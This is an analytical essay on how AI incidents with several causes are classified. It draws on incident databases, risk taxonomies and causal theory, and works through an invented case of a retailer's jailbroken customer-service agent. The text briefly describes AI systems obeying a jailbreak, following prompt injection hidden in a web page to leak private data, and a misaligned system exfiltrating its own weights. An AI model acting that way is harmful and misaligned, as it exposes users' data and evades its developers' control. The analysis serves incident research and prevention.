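# AI harms with several causes, and the limits of sorting them into one category

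## How AI harms are sorted by cause, and why some fit several categories

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, such as when a self-driving car runs over a pedestrian or a false face-recognition match helps get the wrong man jailed. Most people who study incidents sort them by cause. One category is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, against its developer's intentions. Another is malfunction, in which the system fails at its task or behaves in a way its developer and operator did not intend.

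Many AI harms fit more than one category because two or more different kinds of cause contributed to them. These are compound harms. For example, a fraudster may succeed only because the system he attacks is faulty. The fault may matter only because of the deployment context, the setting in which a company puts the system to use, including its permissions, users, safeguards and human oversight. The company may also have skipped the checks that would have caught the fault because of competitive pressure, the incentive to release sooner or test less when rivals might get ahead.

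### Who sorts AI harms, and what for

Some people sort harms to count them. The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database (AIID), which takes submissions from the public, mostly backed by news stories, and passes them to editors. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) put its size at a little over 750 incidents. By March 2026 it held 1,366, built from 5,499 reports, according to an MIT tracker's count reproduced in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, runs another collection, the AI Incidents Monitor. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AIID admits near misses, while the OECD's definition requires that harm occurred.

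The AIID's editors decided early on against a single official classification. In *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* (2021), which announced the first set of categories on the database's blog, Sean McGregor argued that reasonable people will have good reasons to classify the same incident differently. The database therefore hosts several taxonomies, or schemes of categories. One, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, sorts incidents mainly by the harm done. Another, Goals, Methods, and Failures, sorts them by the technical reason the system failed. A third comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks. Coverage is incomplete. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, annotators had applied the CSET scheme to 214 incidents and the failure scheme to 188.

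The AIID's stated aim is prevention, and its editors modeled it on the shared catalogue of software vulnerabilities that security teams use. For prevention, a good category groups cases that need the same fix. Others want to know who was responsible. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) takes the workplace cases from the 1,256 incidents that the AIID held in November 2025 and examines how often the fault lay with developers and how often with something else. Legislators need a definition that makes clear when a company must report an incident. The EU AI Act, for instance, requires reporting of a "serious incident", which it defines mostly by the kind and gravity of the harm.

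A scheme that suits one of these purposes can be useless for another. For example, the failure scheme in the AIID covers only technical failures, so it has no category for a deepfake video that came out as its maker intended, although the database contains many deepfakes.

Even everyday labels imply different amounts of blame to different people. In a comment on a 2023 forum post, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that calling a problem with a product an "accident" sounds to him like an accusation. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, for example, and blame Boeing for them. To him, "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. He agreed that "accident" implies no one is to blame when it isn't about a product.

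### Misuse, accident and structure

By the late 2010s, most writers on AI risk divided it into misuse and accidents (harm from systems behaving in unintended ways). Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, accepted both categories but argued that they cover only the last step before the harm, when a person misuses the technology or a system misbehaves. This leads to remedies aimed only at that step, such as deterring the culprit or making the engineer more careful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed also examining how a technology shapes the incentives around it and how those incentives shape the technology, which they called a structural perspective.

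Their historical example is the railways in 1914. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, Europe's interlocking timetables forced governments to make fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, which helped cause a war that few had planned. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as designed. Similarly, AI that improves the tracking of submarines and missiles could make a state fear for its nuclear deterrent and push it to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system takes part in the fighting.

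Incentives also shape AI systems, and this direction of influence matters more for compound harms. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss a case from early 2018, when a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed brittle vision software, which would make it a plain accident. Investigations then showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Classifying the crash only as an accident leaves out the competitive pressure behind it, which is the part a regulator could most easily have changed.

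Two later schemes keep the broad categories of this division but draw the boundaries differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts with advisers from over 30 countries, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions, and systemic risks. Malfunctions range from fabricated information to scenarios in which nobody can regain control of a system. Systemic risks, such as effects on jobs, arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy. The report notes that the EU AI Act instead uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

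*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, uses four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risk. It defines AGI, artificial general intelligence, as a system as good as the top one per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. It treats misuse much as other schemes do, but splits system failure in two. In misalignment, the AI system "knowingly" causes harm that its developer did not intend, and in a mistake it does so without knowing. Structural risk covers harm from the interplay of several people, organisations or AI systems, where no single fix would have averted it, whether to how one person acted, how well one system was aligned or what safeguards one system had. Google DeepMind's public announcement of the paper (2025) lists "accidents" instead of "mistakes".

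Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" more broadly than usual. They count a system as knowing the reason for a harmful output if that reason lies in the system or its training, where one could in principle find it. A lending model that turns down minority applicants because of a learned bias is therefore misaligned, while a chatbot that jokes about death to someone it doesn't know is at a funeral has made a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* would give no reason to put these two cases in different categories.

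All of these writers agree that the categories overlap. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer structure as a complement to the other two perspectives, and their best example at first seemed to belong to one of those two. The international experts state that their categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. Shah and colleagues go furthest, writing that their four areas are "not a categorization". They expect many real scenarios to be mixtures, such as a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Their areas group harms that call for similar countermeasures, so for a mixture they recommend the countermeasures from each area involved. They leave open whether mixtures also need countermeasures of their own.

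*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, argues that if structure is a way of looking at any risk, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. One can ask only how much structural causes matter in a given case. Similarly, when the categories in any scheme overlap, their shares need not add up to 100 per cent. If someone has made them add up, that person has chosen a single category for each mixed case.

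### A constructed case

The facts of real incidents are often disputed, so an invented one is easier to analyze. Below, "the retailer case" refers to this invented incident.

A retailer is building a customer-service agent, an AI system that chats with customers and can look things up and act on their behalf. A rival launches such an agent, and the retailer brings its own launch forward by four weeks. Soon afterwards customer data leaks. Five factors contributed:

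1. A fraudster jailbreaks the agent, meaning that he writes a prompt that gets the model to break its rules.
2. The model fails to refuse.
3. The agent has permission to read every customer's records, when it needs only those of the customer it is talking to.
4. To save time the retailer cut adversarial testing, in which testers attack a system before criminals can.
5. The rival's launch set the date.

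The table sorts the five by one reading of the definitions in the three schemes, and some entries are debatable.

| Factor | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Jailbreak | misuse | misuse | misuse |
| 2. No refusal | accident | malfunction | cannot be a mistake; perhaps misalignment |
| 3. Excessive access | accident, through an engineer's lack of caution | no category | no category; a missing countermeasure |
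| 4. Testing cut | accident, with structure behind it | no category | no category; a missing countermeasure |
| 5. Rival's launch | structure | no category | not structural |

Only the first row is unanimous. In the second, the model failed by not refusing when it should have, but this failure is not a "mistake" as Shah and colleagues define the term. To separate mistakes from misuse, they stipulate that in a mistake the user did not ask for or intend the harmful result, and the fraudster did intend it. The failure counts as misalignment only if one accepts that whatever made the model give way was a reason inside the system, in their wide sense.

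The middle rows are emptier than one might expect, given that the retailer's security staff would probably start there. Permissions and testing are things that an organisation does or neglects, and schemes that sort harms by whether the person or the machine went wrong have little room for them. The international experts discuss pressure to put speed before risk management, but they treat it as an obstacle to governance, outside their three kinds of risk. An earlier edition of their work, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), has a better-fitting term. It separates risks from "cross-cutting risk factors", conditions that contribute to several risks at once. Competitive pressure seems to be one, because the same haste can leave a system open to fraudsters and prone to errors of its own.

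Two tests classify the leak in the last row differently. By the test that Shah and colleagues apply, it is not structural, because one change to one system's safety controls, such as narrower access to records, would have prevented it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether the *level of risk* would stay about the same if one agent behaved differently. By that test the leak looks structural, because another fraudster would probably try the same thing, and even if this retailer had been less hasty, the next one would still have the same rival. Both answers can be right, since the first test concerns a single leak and the second concerns how often such leaks happen. A company doing a post-mortem will care more about the first and a regulator more about the second, which is one reason they can disagree about what caused the same event.

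### Three reasons why a harm resists a single category

People who code incidents, assigning each case to a category by written rules, find that some cases don't fit in just one. This happens for three different reasons, and fixing one problem can make another worse.

The retailer case is hard to sort because it has several causes. It remains hard to sort even though we know every fact, since the case is invented. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes a similar case, in which an agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions, follows them, and sends a user's private information to a third party. (This attack is called prompt injection.) The developer did too little to filter what the agent takes in, which the paper's framework calls a system factor. The malicious text on the page is a contextual factor. Further investigation will not rule out either factor, because both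 contributed to the harm.

A harm may also have a single obvious cause that sits on the border between two categories. Suppose a clinic uses a general-purpose chatbot, which its provider offers for drafting letters, to advise patients on doses. The clinic means well, but the advice is wrong and a patient falls ill. The clinic misused the chatbot under the coding rules in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), written for a set of 1,901 incidents. Those rules define misuse as use that departs from the provider's intended purpose, and they say deployers can commit it. The same act is not misuse under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which requires that someone deliberately used AI to cause harm.

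Most disputes over how to classify a harm concern carelessness. The clarifications post mentioned Uber's disabled brake as something that could be described as an accident. A commenter objected that the engineers, he thought, must have realised the car would be less safe and had chosen to look good anyway. The post's author largely conceded. Another comment in the same discussion describes a legal scale with more steps than the AI debate usually allows: intent, known side effect, recklessness, negligence, and accident, where nobody could have been expected to know. "Misuse" and "accident" name the two ends of this scale. Many cases probably fall in the middle, since that is where a company cuts corners on a product. One participant in the 2023 thread on the dichotomy understood its author to think that most of the probability of an AI catastrophe might come from negligent, unintended events.

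Other harms are hard to classify because outsiders don't know what happened. The AIID depends on press reports, court filings and other public material. Paeth and colleagues describe entries on crashes that involve the same models of car with the same driver-assistance systems. In one, the car braked on a highway for no reason; in another, it mistook something for a stop sign. Often, though, the reports lack the technical detail needed to distinguish one crash from another. Some of the missing facts are in a company's files, but others are permanently lost because nobody logged the system's inputs or someone destroyed the logs. Even complete logs can't show whether the harm would have happened without the AI system's behaviour, because that course of events never took place. So Paeth and colleagues expect gaps even if reporting becomes mandatory. The failure taxonomy in their database therefore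 marks each annotation as "known" or "potential".

Using more than one label makes sense when a harm has several causes. When the boundary between categories is unclear, extra labels only hide a disagreement about words, and a sharper definition would help more. When facts are missing, extra labels can do harm, because a coder who ticks every cause that seems possible may record an event with one cause as if it had several.

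The opposite error, recording one cause when there were several, is probably more common. If the retailer case were real, the first news story would be about a fraudster who tricked a chatbot. The cut in testing and the reason for the launch date would be in internal emails, which might come out in a lawsuit years later or never. A coder who had only the news story would file the case as misuse without hesitation. Early accounts of Uber's crash blamed the vision software. The switched-off brake and the engineers' worries came to light because a death brought in investigators. Few leaks get that much attention, so an incident that fits neatly into one category may have had other causes that nobody looked for.

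### Several causes, or several harms

"Multiple" can also describe effects, when one event does several kinds of damage. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. The families faced severe financial burdens, many children went into foster care, and the government resigned. Paeth and colleagues discuss the case because an editor cannot tell whether to enter it as one incident or as one for each family, or when it began or ended. These problems of counting harms would remain even if the algorithm had been the only cause.

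The number of causes behind an incident does not determine how many kinds of harm it does. A single software bug can cause one person to lose money and another to lose a job. In the retailer case, five causes combine to produce one leak, which may harm both customers' privacy and their finances.

Some datasets record detail about harms and almost none about causes. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children, assigns each incident exactly one primary failure mode. It codes harm separately, with one code for harm to an individual or a small group and another for what it calls external harm. An incident can therefore have two harm labels but only one recorded cause. Sidhu and colleagues likewise distinguish taxonomies that classify why an incident occurred from those that classify what it did to people, and say one repository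 can sensibly use both. Two labels on an incident are evidence of a compound harm only if both describe why it happened.

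## What it means for several causes to produce one harm

A compound harm has at least two causes, so identifying one requires a way to tell a cause from something that merely happened beforehand. The simplest is the but-for test, which counts something as a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Courts use this test, and Halpern (2015) notes in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* that most recent philosophical definitions of causation start from the same idea.

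### The but-for test

In the retailer's leak, the agent would have kept to its rules without the jailbreak. If the model had refused, the fraudster would have obtained nothing. With narrower permissions, he could have extracted only the record of the account he was logged in to. The other two factors require extra assumptions, which we can make because the case is invented. If full testing would have found this jailbreak and the retailer would then have fixed the weakness, the cut in testing was also a but-for cause. If the retailer would also have kept to its testing schedule had the rival not launched, so was the rival's launch. On these assumptions, all five factors are equally but-for causes.

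In a real case nobody can supply the facts this way, and the answers about testing and the rival's launch would rest on guesses about what the testers would have found. If they would have missed the jailbreak, the cut in testing made no difference, and the rival's launch only brought the leak forward by four weeks. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines a cause as anything without which the event would have come later or not at all, so the rival's launch still qualifies. Someone who only wants to know why the data leaked, not why it leaked when it did, could reasonably leave the launch out.

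Under the test, many conditions also count as causes that nobody would list. The leak would not have happened if customers had never given the retailer their details, or if nobody had invented language models. People leave out such conditions for reasons that have little to do with the test, and how they come to emphasise one cause is a separate question.

A worse problem is that the test sometimes leaves out obvious causes. Suppose that two fraudsters, Adams and Brown, who don't know each other, jailbreak the agent at the same moment, and each takes the whole customer file. If either had not acted, the other would still have leaked the same records, so neither passes the test. The agent's excessive access does pass, because neither fraudster could have succeeded without it. Anyone who relied on the test alone would have to blame the retailer and clear both thieves.

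The failure is even stranger if Adams gets in at noon, the theft sets off an alarm, and the retailer shuts the agent down before Brown tries ten minutes later. Adams plainly caused the leak and Brown did not, but Adams still fails the test because Brown would have succeeded without him. Philosophers call this pre-emption. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, give a legal example in which two fires advance on a house and fire A burns it down before fire B arrives. Many juries would call fire A the actual cause, although the house would have burned down anyway.

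Pre-emption matters for AI because competitors often do similar things. If a company excuses an unsafe release by saying that a rival would have released something just as unsafe a month later, it is applying the but-for test to a case where the test gives the wrong answer.

### Sets of conditions that suffice together

*Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) begins with a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could also have started one. It was not sufficient either, since the house would not have caught fire if there had been nothing inflammable nearby, or if there had been a good sprinkler in the right place. Mackie takes the experts to mean that the short circuit belonged to a set of conditions that was enough for a fire, and that the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. The short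 circuit is therefore an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient set. Mackie called this an "inus condition", after the initials of the four adjectives.

In symbols, A is an inus condition of a result P if P occurs exactly when "(A and X) or Y" holds, and neither A nor X is sufficient alone. X stands for the other members of A's set and Y for all the other sets that would produce P. In the retailer case, let A be the jailbreak. X then includes the model's failure to refuse and the excessive access, while Y covers an employee who sells the customer file, a stolen laptop, and so on. To say that A caused P is usually to claim four things:

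1. A is at least an inus condition of P.
2. A was present.
3. The rest of its set, X, was present.
4. No set in Y that lacks A was complete.

An investigator can call the jailbreak a cause without knowing everything in X and Y, such as every other condition that the leak required. In the same way, a person can know that somebody is at the door without knowing who it is.

Mackie added that a causal question always presupposes a range of cases to compare, which he called the causal field. If we ask why a man developed skin cancer now when he had not before, the answer may be a dose of radiation. If we ask why he developed it when other men exposed to the same radiation did not, radiation cannot be the answer. Competitive pressure can likewise explain why this retailer leaked data this year and not last year, but not why it leaked data when others that rushed out agents under the same pressure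 did not. A study of only companies in a race therefore cannot show that racing causes harm. Mackie conceded that it is "in general an arbitrary matter" whether to treat a feature as a possible cause or as part of the field, although nobody can treat it as both at once.

Mackie's account handles pre-emption well. Adams's theft led the retailer to shut the agent down, and Brown's set needed a working agent. Brown's set was therefore never complete, so Adams meets all four claims. Simultaneous theft is harder. Brown's set is complete and does not contain Adams, so claim 4 fails for Adams, and it fails for Brown for the same reason. Mackie discussed similar cases, in which two bullets hit a man in the heart at once, or lightning strikes a barn just as a tramp throws a burning cigarette into the straw. He accepted that neither candidate meets his analysis, and defended this by saying that we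 would ordinarily hesitate to call either bullet the cause of death. Perhaps we would, but few people would hesitate over Adams and Brown, because each of them stole the file.

Another objection does not need two attackers. Suppose this retailer skips the paperwork whenever it cuts testing, and only then. Missing paperwork then guarantees that the retailer cut testing, so missing paperwork, a jailbreak and excessive access together form a sufficient set. That makes missing paperwork an inus condition of the leak, although filling in the forms would have prevented nothing. Claim 4 doesn't help, since the set containing the cut in testing is complete on exactly the same occasions, which disqualifies both. Mackie did not say that his analysis gives the whole meaning of "cause", and this case is one reason to agree with him. The but-for test does better here, because the leak would still have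 happened if the retailer had filled in the forms.

In *Causes*, the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman (1976) developed a similar model for counting cases of disease, aiming to connect metaphysical notions of cause with the basic measures that epidemiologists use. In his model, a sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions and events that inevitably produces the disease, and each member of the set is a component cause. Epidemiologists draw each sufficient cause as a pie whose slices are its component causes, and most diseases have several sufficient causes.

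The components need not act at the same time. Rothman and Greenland describe someone whose head injury permanently disturbs their balance and who, many years later, falls on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury, the ice, the shoes and the missing handrail are all components of the same causal pie. By the same reasoning, a permission that an engineer set two years before the leak is as much a component as the prompt the fraudster typed that morning.

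In this model, removing any one slice prevents every case that needed that pie, even if nobody has identified the other slices. For example, a retailer that can't stop fraudsters from trying can still narrow the agent's access.

The main weakness of the sufficient-cause model is that data rarely reveal which pies exist. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* notes that several mechanisms are often consistent with the same observed effect, so the model helps more with concepts than with inference. *Unraveling Causality* offers a partial defence, which is that the model addresses "why does it happen?", whereas comparing what happened with what would have happened answers "what if?". The idea that a complete pie inevitably produces the harm also fits AI systems badly, because a chatbot may refuse a prompt once and comply with the same prompt the next time. One can treat chance as another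 slice of the pie, but then every pie has a slice that nobody could have seen beforehand.

### Two attackers, either of whom would have sufficed

Halpern and Pearl kept the but-for idea and changed the circumstances in which one applies it. Their method begins with a model, which consists of variables and equations for how each variable depends on the others. For the simultaneous thefts, let A be 1 if Adams takes the file and 0 if he doesn't, let B be 1 if Brown takes it and 0 if he doesn't, and let L be 1 if the data leak and 0 if they don't. The equation is L = max(A, B), so the data leak if either man takes the file.

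The plain test fails because setting A to 0 leaves L at 1, because of Brown's theft. Halpern and Pearl allow the investigator to change other variables too before running the test. If B is set to 0, L depends entirely on A, so Adams's theft is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is Brown's. To keep almost anything from counting as a cause, they require, roughly, that with Adams's theft in place the leak still occurs however many of the other changes one makes.

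Halpern's 2015 version is stricter because one may hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Brown did take the file, so one may not set B to 0, and neither theft is a cause by itself. Changing both prevents the leak, so the cause is the pair, and each theft is "part of a cause". Halpern sees an advantage in distinguishing partners who needed each other from strangers who did not, since the older versions give the same answer for both. If Adams and Brown had each held half of a password, for example, his version would count each as a cause by itself.

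Modelling pre-emption takes a few more variables. Adams gets the file if he attacks. Brown gets it if he attacks and Adams hasn't already set off the alarm. The data will leak if either of them gets the file. In fact, both attacked, and the alarm kept Brown from getting the file. If Brown's failure to get it is held fixed, nothing would leak without Adams's attack, so Adams's attack is a cause. Without Brown's attack, the data would still leak whichever actual facts are held fixed, so Brown's attack is not a cause.

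| Story | But-for test | Mackie | Halpern and Pearl | Halpern's 2015 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and Brown needed each other | both | both | both | both |
| Either would have sufficed, at the same moment | neither | neither | both | the pair, with each man a part |
| Adams got in first | neither | Adams | Adams | Adams |

Halpern proves that every version of the definition counts but-for causes as causes, so all five factors in the original retailer case qualify. The versions give different answers only when there is some redundancy.

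The usual complaint about the definition is that its answer depends on the model. Suppose that a fraudster steals the customer file on the same night that an unrelated bug emails it to a stranger. If the model has one variable for the fraudster and one for the bug, the two have equal standing. But suppose the investigator cares only whether the leak involved misuse, and replaces the direct effect of the bug with a variable for "the bug leaked the file and there was no misuse". That variable is 0 because there was misuse, so only the fraudster is a cause, and the bug is not even part of one, in any version of the definition. Halpern gives this argument for a forest fire with an arsonist and lightning, and regards the result as correct because a model should reflect what we care about. But an incident form whose only question about causes is "was this misuse?" has the same structure, and its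 designer may not have meant to decide which events count as causes.

Halpern and Pearl call this dependence a feature because it moves the argument to whether one model represents the situation better than another, which is what people argue about in court anyway. That seems right, but it means the definition cannot settle disputes between people who disagree about the model. Halpern also says he knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful.

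The definition has needed repeated revision. In one counterexample, an assassin decides not to poison someone's coffee, and a bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway. Under the older versions, the antidote caused the target to survive. By the same reasoning, a company could claim that its filter prevented a leak in a month when nobody attacked. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, called this problem a "serious defect" and fixed it by also considering which situations are normal. The 2015 version avoids much of the problem without that addition, since the antidote alone no longer counts as a cause. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, argues that the two main theories in this tradition still violate a constraint that any such theory should meet. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic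 Explanation* (2026) builds on the 2015 version and mentions a recent extension by Beckers to models in which outcomes depend partly on chance. Applying the definition to chatbots would require such an extension.

### Four relations between a cause and the rest

These accounts make it possible to separate four relations that the phrase "several causes" covers.

| Relation | Meaning | Example | Does removing one prevent the harm? |
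|---|---|---|---|
| Joint causes | the harm needed each, and neither produced the other | the jailbreak and the excessive access | yes |
| Sequential causes | one produced another, which led to the harm | the rival's launch and the cut in testing | yes, and removing the earlier one usually removes the later one too |
| Duplicate causes | each would have sufficed without the other | Adams and Brown | no |
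| Background condition | the harm needed it, but all the cases under comparison share it | the customers had given their details | yes, but the question takes it for granted |

One harm can involve all four. The rival's launch and the cut in testing are sequential causes, and together they act jointly with the jailbreak, which neither of them produced.

Duplicate causes are easy to miss. If an agent has two separate weaknesses, either of which would let a fraudster in, fixing only one brings no improvement. A company that fixes one and still has leaks may wrongly conclude that the weakness it fixed was harmless.

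Whether something is a background condition depends on the question. Halpern and Pearl point out that an investigator of forest fires can take oxygen for granted, but that oxygen might well be a cause of a fire on Mount Everest. Similarly, a fraud investigator may take competitive pressure for granted because every company in the industry faces it, while a regulator who can relieve that pressure has reason to list it as a cause.

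### Why the shares can add up to 167 per cent

So far the question has been what caused one leak, but regulators and researchers more often ask about many harms at once, as in "what percentage of AI incidents are due to misuse?" Suppose there are four groups of 1,000 deployments each, alike except that fraudsters attempt jailbreaks in some groups and developers rushed the testing in some. The rates in this example are invented.

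| Group | Rate of harm | Harms |
|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 0% | 0 |
| Jailbreak attempts only | 1% | 10 |
| Rushed testing only | 1% | 10 |
| Both | 10% | 100 |
| Total | | 120 |

Suppose nobody attempts jailbreaks. The 10 harms in the second group disappear. The fourth group becomes like the third, and its harms fall from 100 to 10. That prevents 100 of the 120 harms, or 83 per cent. If fraudsters keep trying but no developer rushes the testing, the same calculation gives 83 per cent again. Epidemiologists call each figure an attributable fraction, the share of cases that would not occur if the factor were absent. The two fractions add up to 167 per cent.

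The arithmetic is correct. The fourth group would have had 10 harms without jailbreak attempts and 10 without rushed testing. If the two sets of 10 are different deployments, the group's other 80 harms needed both factors. Removing either factor would prevent those 80, so both fractions include them. Together the fractions count 200 harms because they count 80 of the 120 actual harms twice. Removing both factors would prevent only 120.

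Rothman and Greenland make the same point with hypothetical cancer rates of 1 per 100,000 a year for people who neither smoke nor drink, 4 for smokers, 3 for drinkers and 12 for people who do both. Among those who do both, smoking accounts for 75 per cent of cases and alcohol for 67 per cent. Fractions estimated from real data can also add up to more than 100 per cent. Lee and Wu (2023), in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, cite published fractions for deaths from oesophageal cancer worldwide that total 115.8 per cent, before counting any other cause: smoking 39.1 per cent, alcohol 31.8, a diet low in fruit 19.0, high body mass index 18.6 and chewing tobacco 7.3.

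Forgetting that a harm can have several causes leads to bad arguments. In the 1970s scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that exposures at work caused as much as 40 per cent of cancer. Some critics answered that smoking, diet and alcohol accounted for so much cancer that far less than 40 per cent was left to attribute to work. Rothman and Greenland call this a fallacy, since it assumes that each case has a single cause. It would be the same fallacy to argue that because misuse accounts for 83 per cent of AI harms, better testing can prevent at most 17 per cent. In the example, better testing would prevent 83 per cent.

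One weakness of attributable fractions is that a broad enough category always gets 100 per cent. Rothman and Greenland observe that every disease is 100 per cent environmental if "environment" means everything that isn't genetic, since every sufficient set contains something non-genetic. "Deployment context" has the same problem. Every AI harm happens in some setting, so if the category covers every feature of the setting, every AI harm is attributable to it.

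The fractions also depend on how common the other factors are. If the group with only jailbreak attempts had 9,000 deployments instead of 1,000, and every rate stayed the same, there would be 200 harms, and removing rushed testing would still prevent 100 of them. The share of harms prevented would fall from 83 to 50 per cent, although rushed testing would be as dangerous as before.

With real data, the rates may mislead. The example assumes that the groups are otherwise alike, but real companies that rush their testing probably also hire fewer security staff, and part of the difference between the groups would be due to that. A government also couldn't order the "removal" of a factor such as jailbreak attempts, because the term refers to an imaginary population in which the factor was never present, as Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020) explain in *Revisiting sequential attributable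 fractions*.

### Dividing the overlap

Some people want shares that add up to 100 per cent, for example to draw a pie chart. One way to get them is Lee and Wu's method, which gives the overlap its own share. It divides the 120 harms into 20 for jailbreaks alone, 20 for rushed testing alone and 80 for the two together. The method relies on several assumptions that Lee and Wu admit are difficult to check, including that two sufficient sets never complete at once. If Adams-and-Brown cases are possible, the four rates no longer determine the shares. Suppose that the 10 deployments in the fourth group that jailbreaks alone would have harmed are the same 10 that rushed testing alone would have harmed. Then 90 harms needed both factors instead of 80, although every rate is unchanged. The same data can therefore fit different mechanisms, which is the objection to Rothman's model.

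One way to divide all the harms between the two factors is to remove the factors one after the other. Removing jailbreak attempts first attributes 100 harms to them and the remaining 20 to rushed testing. Removing rushed testing first swaps the figures. The share attributed to misuse is therefore 83 or 17 per cent, depending on the order.

The Shapley value removes the dependence on order by averaging over all the orders. For jailbreaks, the average of 100 and 20 is 60 harms, or 50 per cent, and rushed testing gets the other 50 per cent. Lloyd Shapley proposed the method in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a coalition among its members. Epidemiologists call the same calculation the average attributable fraction. Ferguson and colleagues show that the shares always add up to the fraction that removing all the factors would prevent. The calculation takes much more computation when there are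 many factors. Their study of strokes has ten risk factors, which makes over 3.6 million possible orders, so they take a random sample and advise using at least 1,000 orders.

The data show that 80 harms needed both factors (assuming no duplicates), but the even split of those harms comes from the Shapley value, not from the data. Someone who thinks deliberate wrongdoers should answer for everything they help bring about could assign all 80 to the fraudsters, which would make the overall split 83 to 17. No experiment could show that one division is right and the other wrong, because both imply the same outcome under every possible intervention. Juries make a similar choice when they divide fault by percentage.

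Rothman and Greenland give the example of yellow shanks, a trait that certain fowl develop if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees only one strain turn yellow and concludes that the trait is genetic. Another farmer, who owns only that strain, feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, and concludes that the trait comes from diet. The trait needs both the genes and the corn, and Rothman and Greenland see no reasonable way to assign a portion of the causation to either. Lee and Wu instead leave the question of how to divide the weight of an interaction among factors for further study.

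The Shapley value also depends on how one lists the factors. Suppose that all the rushed testing in the example required both a rival's upcoming launch and a manager's decision to cut testing. Listing these separately gives three factors instead of two: jailbreak attempts, the rival's launch and the manager's decision. Of the six possible orders of removal, jailbreaks go first in two, where removing them prevents 100 harms. In the other four, removing them prevents 20, so the average is about 47. Their share falls from 50 to 39 per cent, and the combined share of the two haste factors rises to 61 per cent. How finely one divides the categories therefore partly determines how much of the harm is attributed to misuse, even when the deployments are the same.

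Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, instead propose fixing one order that follows the sequence of effects. This makes sense when the sequence is known and one factor influences another, as when a change of diet lowers blood pressure. It does not help much with jailbreaks and rushed testing, since neither causes the other. Ordering them by time would assign rushed testing 83 per cent only because the retailer cut its testing before the fraudster arrived.

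If the fourth group had had a 2 per cent rate of harm, the sum of the rates for each factor alone, there would have been 40 harms. Each factor would have accounted for 20 of them, whichever was counted first, and the shares would have added up to 100 per cent. When causes interact, there are several precise ways to define the percentage due to misuse, and they give very different answers for the same 120 harms.

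| More exact question | Harms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In how many harms was there a jailbreak attempt? | 110 | 92% |
| How many harms would not have happened without jailbreak attempts? | 100 | 83% |
| What is the Shapley share of jailbreaks, with haste as one factor? | 60 | 50% |
| What is it with haste as two factors? | 47 | 39% |
| How many further harms would ending jailbreak attempts prevent if no one rushed testing? | 20 | 17% |

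## How one cause gets picked as the cause

Two cars collide after one of them runs a red light. The crash also depended on the other car entering the junction on green and on the space between them being empty, but almost everyone will say that the car that ran the light caused it. Henne (2021) uses this example to introduce what researchers call the causal selection problem. Causal selection means picking one or a few of the many conditions that contributed to an outcome and calling them "the cause". In the retailer case, all five factors pass the but-for test equally well, yet a newspaper would probably report that a fraudster caused the leak.

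Philosophers long thought that picking out one cause as the cause was not worth their attention. John Stuart Mill held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions and that we have no right to reserve the name for one of them. David Lewis dismissed the practice as "invidious discrimination" and said he had nothing to say about it. Bebb and Beebee, in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, call this the egalitarian view. They illustrate an awkward consequence of it with a gardener, Jack, who fails to water some plants that then die. The plants would also have lived if the Queen had watered them, so on the egalitarian view her failure is as much a cause as his. Few people would agree, and their reasons follow fairly regular patterns.

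### Deliberate acts and abnormal conditions

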